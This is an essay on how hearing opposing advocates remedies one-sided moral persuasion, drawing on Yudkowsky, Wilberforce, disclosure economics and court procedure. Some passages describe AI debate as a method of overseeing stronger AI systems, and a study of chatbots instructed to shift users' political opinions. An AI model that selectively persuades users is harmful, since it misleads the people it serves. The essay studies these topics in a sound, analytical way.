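# Hearing opposing advocates as a remedy for one-sided moral persuasion

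## One-sided moral argument and the proposal to hear the other side

Hearing the other side means listening to an opponent argue against a conclusion before accepting an argument for it. Philosophers have recommended the practice for private opinion, common-law courts organise trials around it, and since 2018 AI researchers have proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It applies to many moral arguments, because someone who wants to persuade others that eating meat is wrong, or that a war is just, will usually present what favours that view and leave out the rest. The audience then decides from a one-sided selection of the relevant facts and arguments.

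An *advocate* here is anyone, human or AI, who argues for a conclusion fixed in advance, such as a barrister, a campaigner, or a chatbot whose operator has instructed it to change people's minds. The *judge* is whoever hears the argument and decides, whether a court, an AI model, or a person making up their own mind. *Filtered evidence* is evidence that someone chose to present because it supports a particular conclusion. None of these terms implies dishonesty, since an advocate may believe everything they say and filtered evidence may be entirely true.

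### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with an imaginary salesman called the clever arguer. One of two sealed boxes, A and B, holds a diamond, and various signs bear on which one it is. For example, boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do. The owner of box B pays the arguer to make the case for B. The arguer recites only the signs that favour B to a buyer who cannot look at the boxes herself. By law he may say only true things.

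Every item on the list is real evidence, so it seems the buyer ought to move a little towards B each time she hears one. But if she does that, and the arguer has enough signs to choose from, he can make her believe whatever he likes.

The way out is to notice that she has learned both that box B has a blue stamp and that a man paid to praise the box chose to mention it. How much his choice tells her depends on how he decides what to mention. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky answers that the probability of a heads bias could be almost anything until the listener knows why the speaker mentioned those flips. If the speaker chose those three flips before tossing the coin, the report is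 fairly strong evidence of a heads bias. If he always reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the same report is evidence of a tails bias. If he wanted the listener to believe in a heads bias and would have named any three heads he could find, the report tells her very little, because a tails-biased coin will also usually produce at least three heads in ten flips.

True statements can mislead a listener who mistakes them for a fair sample. The mistake is in a sense hers, but the arguer relies on her making it.

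### What a moral advocate can leave out

A *consideration* here is any fact, testimony, principle, analogy or objection that somebody offers for or against a moral conclusion. An advocate can leave out harms, including who suffers them and how many there are. He can leave out the testimony of the people affected, or quote only those who are content. He can also leave out rival principles. Someone arguing from total welfare need not mention rights or promises, and someone arguing from rights need not mention what is lost by respecting them. Finally, he can leave out parallel cases where the same reasoning leads to a conclusion that neither he nor his audience would accept.

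A missing principle or analogy is harder to spot than a missing stamp, because the buyer knows that boxes have stamps and can ask about box A, while a listener who has never thought of the parallel case doesn't know to ask about it.

One example comes from the House of Commons debate of 12 May 1789, in which William Wilberforce opened the parliamentary case against the slave trade. He answered evidence that a Mr Norris, speaking for the Liverpool merchants, had given to the Privy Council about conditions on the ships. Parliament kept no official record at the time, but the two printed versions in *William Wilberforce's 1789 Abolition Speech* both contain this answer, though they differ a good deal elsewhere. Norris had described quarters scented with frankincense, plentiful beads for the women, and captives for whom "the song and dance are promoted". Wilberforce replied that it would have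 been fairer to explain the word *promoted*. He said crews made the captives dance in their chains for exercise, under threat of the lash and sometimes while being lashed. He added that at least 12.5 per cent died on the passage, another 4.5 per cent in Jamaica before the day of sale, and a third more during the "seasoning", the period of acclimatisation that followed.

By Wilberforce's account, Norris's sentence about the dancing was true but omitted the lash. The captives' testimony was also missing, and Wilberforce only partly made up for this, because the witnesses he drew on in this passage were surgeons, a captain, a man whose job had been to "dance" the male captives, Sir George Yonge and a committee of the Jamaican legislature.

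### Ignoring, discounting, or hearing an opponent

Before Wilberforce spoke, a member of the House could have ignored Norris's evidence on the ground that Norris spoke for the merchants. The member would have avoided being misled, but would also have lost any true information Norris brought. The same objection applies to most arguments, since most people who argue for something want it to be believed. A listener could therefore use "that evidence was filtered" to dismiss any point they dislike. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument" and warns his readers against it. A blue stamp on box B is still evidence, whoever mentions it. He does think people have good reason to be wary when they are new to a question and have heard only one side. But people who are annoyed by an argument against their own view have probably already heard the best arguments for it, so they have no reason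 to imagine unheard facts in their favour and should let the new one count.

A more moderate listener keeps the advocate's facts but gives them less weight. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky and his readers worked out a rule for how much less. The listener asks how good a case an arguer of this skill could make if the evidence were evenly balanced. She moves towards his conclusion if the actual case is better than that, moves away if it is worse, and stays where she was if it is about what she expected. Yudkowsky added that she should watch for when the arguer stops talking, since until then he might have more to offer. On this rule, a thin case from a capable and well-paid advocate counts against the box he is arguing for.

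The rule is good, but it requires the listener to know roughly how many signs there were to pick from and how hard the arguer looked, and she rarely does. She can guess at this for boxes, but I doubt anyone knows how many decent arguments a competent person should be able to find for an unjust trade or a just reform. Most listeners will instead use a cruder rule and discount the arguments of anyone who seems to want something by the same amount.

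*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) gives some idea of what that cruder discount does. In two studies, 3,208 Americans gave their view on a political topic before and after talking with a chatbot instructed to shift it. Some first read a short warning that such systems can be set up to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. Without the warning, views moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot argued. The warning cut the movement roughly in half (48 per cent, 95% interval 37 to 60). In the second study, also telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

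That is a large effect for a paragraph of text, though the work has not yet been peer reviewed. It doesn't show that anyone judged better, because the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, and text that halves the effect of a bad argument may also halve the effect of a good one. Orchinik and Rand leave to future work how to reduce the influence of manipulative AI while keeping the benefit of accurate AI.

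The same difficulty arises with human reformers. Wilberforce told the House not to trust "the reasonings of interested men", yet he introduced himself as an advocate and said that learning about the Middle Passage had left his mind "completely made up" for abolition, whatever the consequences. He spoke from conviction, while the merchant Norris was defending a trade, but people who argue from conviction also select their evidence. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that people constantly suppress facts and misrepresent their opponents "in perfect good faith". A listener who discounts everyone with a fixed conclusion must therefore discount Wilberforce as well as Norris.

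Discounting all advocates equally also puts reforms at a disadvantage, because they need people to argue for them, while established practices continue without advocates. Listeners who do this stay close to the opinions they started with, which tend to be the prevailing ones. They also become suspicious of evidence because of the motive that often led someone to collect it. Thomas Clarkson, who travelled to collect evidence for the abolition campaign, recorded in *The History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition* (1808) that he had "great difficulties in obtaining it". People seldom take that kind of trouble over a question on which they have no view.

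Still, an audience that discounts rhetoric gives advocates a reason to bring evidence. Wilberforce cited death figures because he did not want to rely too much on description. But advocates can select figures too. The newspaper version of his speech also gives a death rate of about three per cent for voyages from the coast around Sierra Leone, which a defender of the slave trade could have quoted alone.

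Hearing an opponent can give a listener facts that he would not get by ignoring or discounting an argument. A member of the House who discounted the account of cheerful singing and dancing would have believed it a little less, but he would not have learned about the lash. He needed someone with a reason to find out about it and tell him. According to Hansard, a speaker in the 1807 debate assumed that nobody would still defend the "luxuries of the middle passage". But he supported the measure and spoke after many years of campaigning, so his remark is weak evidence of what the exchange of arguments achieved by itself. Yudkowsky estimates that two clever arguers, one for each box, are almost as good as one curious inquirer. He limits this to cases with two boxes, and many real questions have more than two sides.

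### Mill, the courts and AI debate

Mill argued that people should hear opposing arguments when forming their own opinions. In mathematics, he wrote, all the argument is on one side, so a student can learn the proofs without hearing objections. In morals, religion and politics, he thought that three-quarters of the argument for any disputed opinion consists in dispelling the appearances that favour a different one. He concluded that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", and that someone who cannot answer the opposing reasons, or doesn't know them, ought to suspend judgment. Cicero studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own in order to win in court, and Mill wanted people to do the same in order to find the truth. He also wanted them to hear the opposing case from those who believe it, because he considered the ability to judge well between two sides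 when only one has an advocate to be among the rarest mental gifts.

Courts have built the idea into their procedures. In an *adversarial procedure*, opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral judge decides. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, the judge or another neutral official leads the search for evidence. In *Anti-Inquisitorialism*, Sklansky (2009) quotes Justice Scalia of the US Supreme Court, who distinguishes the two by whether the judge conducts the investigation. Sklansky also shows that American judges have not kept to one definition, and that most Continental lawyers describe their modern systems as mixed. Inquisitorial courts also have advocates. According to Louisiana State University's law school, attorneys in these courts still present the facts in the light that best suits their clients, but they may not withhold material facts.

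The legal maxim is *audi alteram partem*, hear the other side, which a judge in *Ridge v Baldwin (No 1)* (1963) traced back "many centuries in our law". The Australian judge James Edelman (2015), in *Why Do We Have Rules of Procedural Fairness?*, sets out competing reasons for it. A hearing may lead to better decisions, make the public readier to accept them, or be something that decision-makers owe to a person's dignity. Supporters of the dignity view often cite Genesis, where God questions Adam before sentencing him although he already knows the answer. Only the first reason concerns filtered evidence. Lord Justice Bingham supported it in *Regina v Chief Constable of the Thames Valley Police, Ex parte Cotton* (1990), observing that until people have had the chance to put their case, it may not be easy to know what case they could have put.

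The newest version of the proposal replaces the human advocates with AI models. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *AI debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. The method depends on their claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that experiments must determine whether this holds in a given setting. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI model, like the clever arguer, argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges who heard a debate improved on their prior beliefs, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while consultancy brought no such gain. Researchers can score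 these answers because they know which ones are correct, but nobody has an answer key for a disputed moral question.

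## How an opposing advocate restores omitted evidence

Suppose a listener wants to know whether a practice is morally acceptable and starts at even odds. Ten considerations bear on the question. If the practice is acceptable, each consideration independently favours it with probability 0.6 and counts against it with probability 0.4. If it is unacceptable, the two probabilities swap. Each favourable consideration therefore multiplies the odds that the practice is acceptable by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. In this case, four favour the practice and six count against it.

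An advocate for the practice presents the four. A naive listener, who takes whatever she hears as a fair sample, multiplies her even odds by 1.5 four times to get about 5 to 1, or 84 per cent. Then an opponent presents the other six. She divides by 1.5 six times and ends at 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. The opponent changed her estimate by supplying what the first advocate left out, and he did not have to refute anything because everything the first advocate said was true.

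The example assumes that the question has a right answer, that considerations tend to favor that answer, and that all ten carry the same weight. A philosopher could dispute each assumption, and equal weight is probably the least realistic.

### Inferring the missing evidence from silence

A more sophisticated listener can reach 31 per cent without an opponent. She hears only the four favourable considerations, but she knows that there are ten and that the advocate mentions every one that helps him, so the other six must count against the practice. In the coin example from *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the same reasoning turns odds of 8 to 1 in favour of a heads bias into 16 to 1 against it.

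An advocate has a reason to mention everything that helps him if the listener counts every consideration he omits against him. If five of the ten considerations favoured the practice and he mentioned only four, she would settle at 31 per cent instead of 50, so he mentions the fifth. If only four favour it, he would like to claim five, but he can't as long as she can check what he says. Whatever the true number is, he does best by presenting all of his favourable considerations, so she is right to count his omissions against him, a result economists call unravelling.

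Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who want a particular decision but can only give her verifiable information. They concluded that she may not need competing informants if she is strategically sophisticated and knows a good deal about the relevant variables and what her informants want.

A listener can draw conclusions from what an advocate leaves out only once he has finished. In the ten-consideration example, a listener who has heard four points and sees that the advocate is still talking knows only that at least four considerations favour the practice, so her confidence in it is about 60 per cent. If he finishes without offering a fifth, her confidence falls to 31 per cent.

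All of this depends on her knowing that there are ten considerations. The table gives the probability she should reach after hearing the same four points, for different beliefs about the total.

| Considerations she thinks exist | Probability that the practice is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 4 | 84% |
| 6 | 69% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 12 | 16% |

A listener weighing a moral question rarely knows the number, so she could end up almost anywhere in this range.

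The listener also has to know how well informed the advocate is. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study informants who sometimes have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, which makes their silence ambiguous. Suppose the advocate in the example had only a one-half chance of finding each consideration. His silence about one of them may then mean that he never found it. Each silence now multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.8 instead of 0.4/0.6, and the listener who hears four points ends with a probability of 69 per cent.

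Even when inference from silence works, she learns only that six considerations count against the practice, not what they are. This makes no difference in the example, because they all weigh the same. In a real case, she would want to know whether they are inconveniences or deaths, and who suffers them. She would also need to know what the objections are if she wanted to reform the practice.

### When opposed interests are enough

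Most listeners are less sophisticated or less well informed than this, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone is not generally sufficient for them. One reason is that a second advocate may want the same decision as the first. If he repeats the same four considerations, the naive listener learns nothing, and if she mistakes them for four new ones, her estimate rises to 96 per cent. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) similarly argues that extra newspapers add little if they all reprint the same wire stories.

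An advocate who wants the opposite decision is more useful. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the condition behind this result in *Competition in Persuasion*. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, in every state of the world, some informant wants that state known. A state of the world is a full account of the relevant facts, such as which four considerations favour the practice and which six do not. In an equilibrium, no informant would gain by changing what he discloses, given what the others disclose.

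Suppose the informants have all settled on what to disclose, and in some state the listener still ends up with a mistaken belief. By assumption, one of them would rather she knew the truth. He knows it and can prove it without any loss to himself, so he would gain by disclosing it. Their choices were therefore not an equilibrium.

Two opposed advocates meet the condition indirectly, because whichever way the listener is mistaken, one of them wants to correct her. One wants her probability as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible, so neither is aiming for 31 per cent. But if she is at 84 per cent, the opponent gains by presenting the six unfavourable considerations. If she had heard only those six, she would be at 8 per cent, and the first advocate would gain by presenting his four.

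This argument does not depend on how the listener interprets silence. She only has to recognise a good consideration when she hears it. An opponent is therefore most useful to a listener who has no idea how many considerations there are, which on moral questions is nearly everyone. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reached a related result for an idealised civil trial. Their jurors have their own prior beliefs and treat selected evidence as a random sample, but still reach the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

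Gentzkow and Shapiro illustrate the benefit with the Crédit Mobilier scandal of the 1870s, which concerned bribes to mostly Republican members of the US Congress. The Republican *Albany Evening Journal* called the accusation a "lie", while Democratic and independent papers gave the story more space and reported more of the key facts. Many people in large cities read several papers, and someone who bought one of each kind could put the facts together. Eventually the Republican papers reported as many of the key facts as the others. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the Republican editors did not want readers to learn the story elsewhere and stop trusting them.

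The example is easy because the papers disagreed about whether the bribes had happened, and nobody was defending bribery. The remedy also worked directly only for people who read both sides. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that the case for advocacy in court would fail if half the jury heard only the defence and the other half only the prosecution.

### When competition reveals less

Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition leads both companies to reveal nothing. Each company sells a drug that works well for any given patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug would work for them or tell them nothing.

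If neither company discloses, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If both disclose, each sells to 34 per cent. But if only one discloses, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival to 40, because most patients learn that the first drug won't work for them, and those who always buy something buy the rival's instead. Each company therefore sells more by not disclosing, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would disclose everything.

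Full disclosure becomes an equilibrium if each company can also disclose how well its competitor's drug works, because each would want to reveal the weaknesses of the other's drug.

Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this with a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness. In their model, the informants start with no private evidence and choose which public, costless investigations to run. The condition holds if each informant, whatever the others reveal, can bring about on his own any more informative result that the group could have produced. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that when it holds, competing informants never reveal strictly less than colluding ones would, whatever their preferences. When it fails, competing informants reveal less under some preferences. The first half of the proof resembles the argument about opposed advocates. If collusion would reveal more, at least one informant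 must prefer that outcome, and since he can bring it about alone, he will.

Many moral disputes do not meet the condition. Two armies accused of atrocities may each have good records of what their own soldiers did and poor records of what the enemy did. Although they are opponents, they could be like drug companies that can report only on their own products.

Doubt can also help one side more than the other. In another example from the same paper, one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and its rival does not. Uncertainty about the ingredients' safety hurts the first company and mildly helps the second. If neither can settle the question alone, the first investigates as much as it can and the second does nothing, so consumers learn less than they would if the companies pooled their efforts. Defenders of an established practice may be in the second company's position, since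 a public in doubt will often leave things as they are.

An opponent may make an advocate less forthcoming when disclosure is costly. In the model that Kartik and colleagues use, each informant may have his own independent piece of evidence. If disclosure is free, he discloses exactly what he would have disclosed alone, so a second advocate only adds evidence. If disclosure is costly, each informant discloses less when the other discloses more. An advocate whose evidence is only mildly helpful to him expects the other informant's evidence, on average, to move the listener towards what he privately believes. He would then get part of the benefit of speaking even if he stayed silent, so he has less reason to disclose. Kartik and colleagues say it is not hard to construct cases in which a decision-maker does worse with two opposed informants than with one, and they use this to qualify arguments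 for adversarial procedures.

If concealing information costs more than disclosing it, the effect reverses, and an extra informant makes the others more forthcoming and always benefits the decision-maker. The paper's example of such a cost is the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

Moral advocates face risks both in disclosing information and in withholding it. Publishing a victim's testimony may expose the victim to retaliation. But an advocate may lose his audience if his opponent catches him hiding something important, which seems to have worried the Republican editors. It is hard to say in general which risk is greater. An audience can make concealment riskier by remembering who left things out.

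### What a listener can check in a moral argument

The argument for full disclosure rests on the assumption that listeners can confirm a consideration once somebody presents it, which is reasonable for factual premises. Witnesses could say, for example, whether crews on slave ships made captives dance under threat of the lash, and a member of Parliament who doubted Wilberforce's witnesses could have looked for others.

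The listener can also check whether an argument is consistent. Suppose an advocate says people may eat animals because animals cannot reason, and an opponent replies that newborn babies cannot reason either. The listener does not have to trust the opponent's motives, because she can see for herself that the principle, as stated, covers both cases. She then has to drop the principle, amend it, or accept what it implies about babies. An opponent is especially valuable for raising considerations of this kind. The listener could not have inferred this one from the first advocate's silence, because she had no list of parallel cases to compare with what he said, but she can test it herself once she hears it.

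Other considerations rest on an intuition, such as that killing is worse than letting die, or on a judgment of relative importance, such as how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's pleasure. An opponent can make sure the listener thinks about these, but he can't prove them as he could prove a fact by producing a witness.

Suppose the advocates have disclosed all ten considerations, four favourable and six unfavourable. If the listener weights them equally, she should be at 31 per cent. If she thinks one of the favourable considerations is worth three ordinary ones, she should be at 50 per cent, and if she thinks the same of one of the unfavourable ones, she should be at 16 per cent. Even with full disclosure, her answer depends heavily on how she weights the considerations.

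Each advocate will recommend the weights that suit him. The closest formal treatment of this problem is *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), which considers two parties who offer a court rival models of how the evidence came about. A party that moves further from the most likely interpretation is less likely to win, but gains more if it does. When the court cannot perfectly tell which model is more likely, its decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the court gets better at telling the models apart or as it receives more evidence.

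Moral weights differ from statistical models in ways that could matter, so the result does not apply to them directly. If anything, the moral listener seems worse off than a court. More evidence may show a court which model is wrong, but more evidence about how much hens suffer in cages won't show how much their suffering should count. Two advocates who exaggerate in opposite directions probably won't leave the listener in the right place between them.

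The opponent must also have access to the evidence. Wilberforce could answer Norris because people who had worked in the trade had described what they knew. Without their accounts, he would still have had a reason to correct Norris but little evidence to use. The formal argument assumes that the informant who wants the truth known already has it, and does not cover what would make him look for it.

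### When both sides prefer to leave something out

Opposing advocates may still share an interest. Suppose the practice is keeping hens in cages. An advocate for cage farmers presents the four considerations in its favour, and an advocate for free-range farmers argues against him. Two of the six objections to cages are that egg producers commonly kill male chicks soon after they hatch and kill hens once they stop laying well. Free-range producers commonly do both too, so their advocate mentions only the other four objections.

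The naive listener has now heard four considerations on each side and settles at 50 per cent. Hearing only the cage farmers' advocate would have left her at 84, further from 31, so the second advocate has helped. A sophisticated listener who knows there are ten considerations could still infer that the two missing ones count against cages, because the cage farmers' advocate would have mentioned anything that helped him. But few listeners will try this, and those who believe they have heard both sides have less reason to.

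A result by Gentzkow and Kamenica covers such cases. Suppose every informant has access to the same investigations and the Blackwell condition in their paper holds, which is about as favourable a setting as one could ask for. A given amount of disclosure is then an equilibrium exactly when no informant would gain from disclosing more. Competition therefore gives advocates no reason to reveal a fact that would benefit none of them.

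When a question has more than two answers, opposing advocates may both omit the best one, but only if neither prefers it to what the listener would otherwise do. Suppose that a practice could be kept, reformed or ended, that reform is the best answer, and that one advocate argues for keeping the practice and the other for ending it. If the listener is about to keep the practice unchanged, the abolitionist may tell her about the reform because he prefers it to no change, and if she is about to end the practice, its defender may tell her because he prefers reform to abolition. But if she is evenly torn between keeping and ending it, and each advocate values the reform at less than half of an outright win, each would rather take his chances than mention the reform.

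Advocates may also stay silent because they fear the reply. The formal results mostly assume that everyone discloses at once, whereas people in a debate take turns. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when informants take turns, each may withhold something he would like known, because revealing it would lead others to reveal more and leave him worse off. In an argument about a war, for instance, each side might avoid mentioning the other's mistreatment of prisoners because the other would reply with the same charge. Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe a case in which every informant would like the public to know both of two facts but would rather it knew neither than only one. If each informant can reveal just one fact, there is an equilibrium in which they all say nothing.

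One response is to add an advocate with a different interest. Someone who thinks nobody should keep hens for eggs has good reason to mention the chicks, and someone who favours the reform has good reason to describe it. This works when the new advocate wants people to learn what the others omit, and the number of advocates is a poor guide to that. Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that, for news, the theory shows that beliefs become accurate as the number of competitors grows large, but not that adding one more always helps.

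## How courts use partisans to search for evidence

In a common-law trial, the opposing advocates usually have to find the evidence they disclose, and the court leaves nearly all of that work to them.

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports an experiment on how lawyers search for evidence, using a simple invented case. Adams and Zemp, old friends who have begun to gamble heavily together, meet at a tavern. Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws an object in his direction, and Adams stabs him in the stomach with a piece of glass. The law forbids more force than Adams believed necessary, or than a reasonable person in his place would have believed necessary, and the only question is whether he exceeded that limit.

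### Who searches, who questions and who decides

In an adversarial procedure, the prosecutor and Adams's lawyer each investigate before the trial. The prosecutor might look for a drinker who saw Zemp back away, and Adams's lawyer for someone who had heard Zemp threaten Adams. At the trial, each side calls and questions its own witnesses. The other side then cross-examines each witness to test whether they could have seen the fight, have told the story differently before, or have left something out. The side that called the witness may then ask more questions, called redirect examination. If there is a jury, the judge decides which evidence the jurors may hear and explains the law to them, and the jurors decide what happened.

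The presiding judge does not investigate the case or receive a file from someone who has. In *The Search for Truth*, a lecture given after nine years as a US federal trial judge, Frankel (1975) explains why judges should also be slow to question witnesses. American judges may ask questions, but higher courts often reverse them for asking too many, and Frankel thought most of those reversals were right. A judge who intervenes from what Frankel called "Olympian ignorance" may expose something one side is hiding and never learn what the other side is hiding. He may also pursue an idea that the lawyers have already studied and dropped, and jurors may take his questions as a hint about the verdict. Frankel disliked the role of umpire early in his career, but he came to suggest questions to the lawyers more often than he asked them himself. By his account, Judge Charles Wyzanski, whom he admired,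 had instead become more active with age.

In an inquisitorial procedure, an official would investigate the tavern fight. In the traditional Continental version, an investigating magistrate questions Adams, Zemp and the witnesses and collects the results in a file. The trial judge reads the file before the trial and leads the questioning in court. Adams still has a lawyer, who can propose witnesses and questions. In Germany, prosecutors now investigate, and the law requires them to look for facts in the suspect's favour as well as against him.

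Continental civil cases fit this description less well. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) argue that it is a mistake to say these cases differ from American ones because the judge gathers the facts. They see the main differences in what the parties do in the preliminary phase, how the parties obtain evidence from each other, how involved the judge becomes, and who examines witnesses and how.

### Why a single investigator may stop early

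Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher, and John Randall, a lawyer, gave the best-known argument for relying on partisans in a 1958 report for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. They argued that a decision-maker who has to work out a dispute alone needs a provisional theory of what happened to tell which facts are relevant. Early on, a familiar explanation seems to fit. After that, he gives more weight and attention to evidence that confirms it than to evidence that contradicts it, until the provisional theory has become his conclusion without his noticing.

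Fuller and Randall thought even a careful, unbiased investigator could settle on an explanation too soon. An investigator of the tavern fight might hear about the gambling, take the fight for a quarrel over money, and stop asking whether Adams feared for his life. Two opposing advocates keep both explanations open for longer, because one advocate will lose if the decision-maker settles too soon.

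This describes a danger without measuring it, and there are other ways to guard against it. John Langbein, an American legal historian, defended the German approach in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). He pointed out that German lawyers monitor the court's inquiry, nominate witnesses, suggest further questions and argue about what the evidence means. Partisans can therefore challenge the judge's theory without being in charge of gathering the evidence.

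Fuller and Randall's investigator stops searching early because his thinking is biased. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed in *Advocates* that even an unbiased investigator may stop early because of how he is rewarded.

Suppose a council can tighten its rules on keeping hens, relax them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for tightening and, separately, evidence for relaxing. Searching for either kind takes £300 worth of effort and has a one-in-four chance of finding something solid. If only one search succeeds, the council changes the rules in that direction. If both succeed or both fail, it leaves them as they are. The council can't see how hard anyone searched, and it can base pay only on what it decides.

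It first hires one person to look into both sides. It doesn't pay him for leaving the rules the same, because he could earn that by doing nothing. Instead, it offers him £1,600 if the rules change. If he searches on both sides, exactly one search succeeds with probability 3/8, so he expects £600, which only covers his effort. If he searches on one side, he expects £400 for £300 of effort, a gain of £100, so he searches on only one. A second search helps him if the first fails, but he loses his reward if both succeed.

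The council would have to offer a prize of £2,400 before he would search both sides, and it would then expect to pay £900 for £600 worth of work. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no prize would be large enough.

Now suppose the council hires two people and promises each £1,600 if it moves in his direction. Each wins when his search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens with probability 3/16. He therefore expects £300 if he searches, which is what the effort costs him, and nothing if he doesn't. The council obtains both searches for £600. It also avoids a problem with the single investigator, who would lose his prize if he reported solid evidence on both sides and so would be tempted to suppress half of it.

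The result depends heavily on the assumption that the council can pay only for decisions. If it could pay £1,200 for each solid piece of evidence, whichever side it supported, one investigator would search both sides at an expected cost of £600. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

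The second advocate can be expensive in other ways. In the example, the two investigators look for different things, but real opponents often interview the same witnesses and hire rival experts, so some of each side's spending only offsets the other's. Parisi, in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats a lawsuit as this kind of contest and argues that adversarial procedure leads the parties to spend more in total. But Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure costs society less for a given level of justice. They add that an inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the parties' own wealth limits what they can investigate.

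An advocate must also want to win. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Carrie Buck's lawyer apparently did not want to win, though the state of Virginia was seeking to sterilise her.

### Experiments on searching and disclosing

Lind and colleagues tested whether advocates search harder than neutral investigators. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the Adams and Zemp case. Each student had five opportunities to buy facts with points, and each extra fact cost more than the last. The students believed that the points they kept would raise their pay.

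The experimenters told half the students to advance one party's interests, and made part of their pay depend on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also told each student which instructions the opponent had received. They arranged for 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts each student found to favour that student's side.

When the facts were balanced or favourable, the advocates bought about as many facts as the neutral students. When only a quarter of the facts favoured their client, they bought more, averaging 24.5 against a neutral opponent and 27.5 against another advocate, while the neutral students averaged 19.0 and 21.5. The groups had only eight students each, but the difference between advocates and neutral students was statistically significant. Advocates who had a strong case and faced another advocate bought the fewest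 facts, 17.0 on average.

The students then chose which facts to give the judge. Neutral students passed on facts in about the same proportions as they had found them, while advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. The researchers paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both sides. The table shows the approximate share of presented facts that favoured one party, depending on that party's share of the facts the pair had found.

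| Found in the party's favour | Both sides neutral | Both sides advocates | Only this party has an advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 64% | 88% |

Some rough arithmetic explains the 36 per cent. An advocate with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, a quarter of them favourable, so he had about 7 to present. His opponent bought 17, three-quarters of them favourable, so he had about 13. Of the 20 facts presented, 7 therefore favoured the weaker case, or 35 per cent. The case looked closer than it would have if the students had presented everything they found, because the advocate with the weaker case had bought more facts.

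Lind and colleagues thought the losing side's extra effort could be useful. The first facts that lawyers find may be an unlucky sample, and neutral investigators will pass on any error in it. The extra effort partly corrects that error. But if the first facts were representative, it makes the better case look weaker than it is, and a judge who sees 36 per cent can't tell which has happened. A judge who knew how many facts each side had bought could partly allow for this, but one who simply counts the facts is open to false balance.

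The experiment gives little support to the common claim that adversarial procedure brings out the most facts. The pairs gave the judge an average of 18 to 20 different facts under every arrangement, with no reliable difference between arrangements. The experiment also could not show how much a longer search helps, because the experimenters had fixed the mix of facts. A student with a weak case could buy more facts but could never discover that the case was stronger than it looked. The students also worked in separate cubicles, sometimes against opponents who did not exist, and nobody could cross-examine anyone.

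In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures uncover hidden facts. Participants disputed the division of a sum of money, and one party had a reason to conceal a decisive fact. The opposing parties asked the questions in the adversarial version, while the decision-maker asked them in the inquisitorial version. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered the fact more often when the opponent knew nothing about it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it.

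If Zemp remembered making a threat, Zemp's lawyer would know to ask about it, whereas an official might never think to. But if only Adams knew that he had bragged about wanting a fight, Zemp's lawyer would have no advantage over a judge. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) similarly uses a theoretical model to weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal official. In the model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages a sample. Neither procedure is better in every case.

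Sometimes neither hearing the parties nor investigating alone uncovers the fact. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* gives a model in which hearing the parties is strictly better, even if an arbitrator investigating alone would on average be as well informed as the parties. This is partly because the arbitrator can count silence more heavily against the party who was more likely to know the fact.

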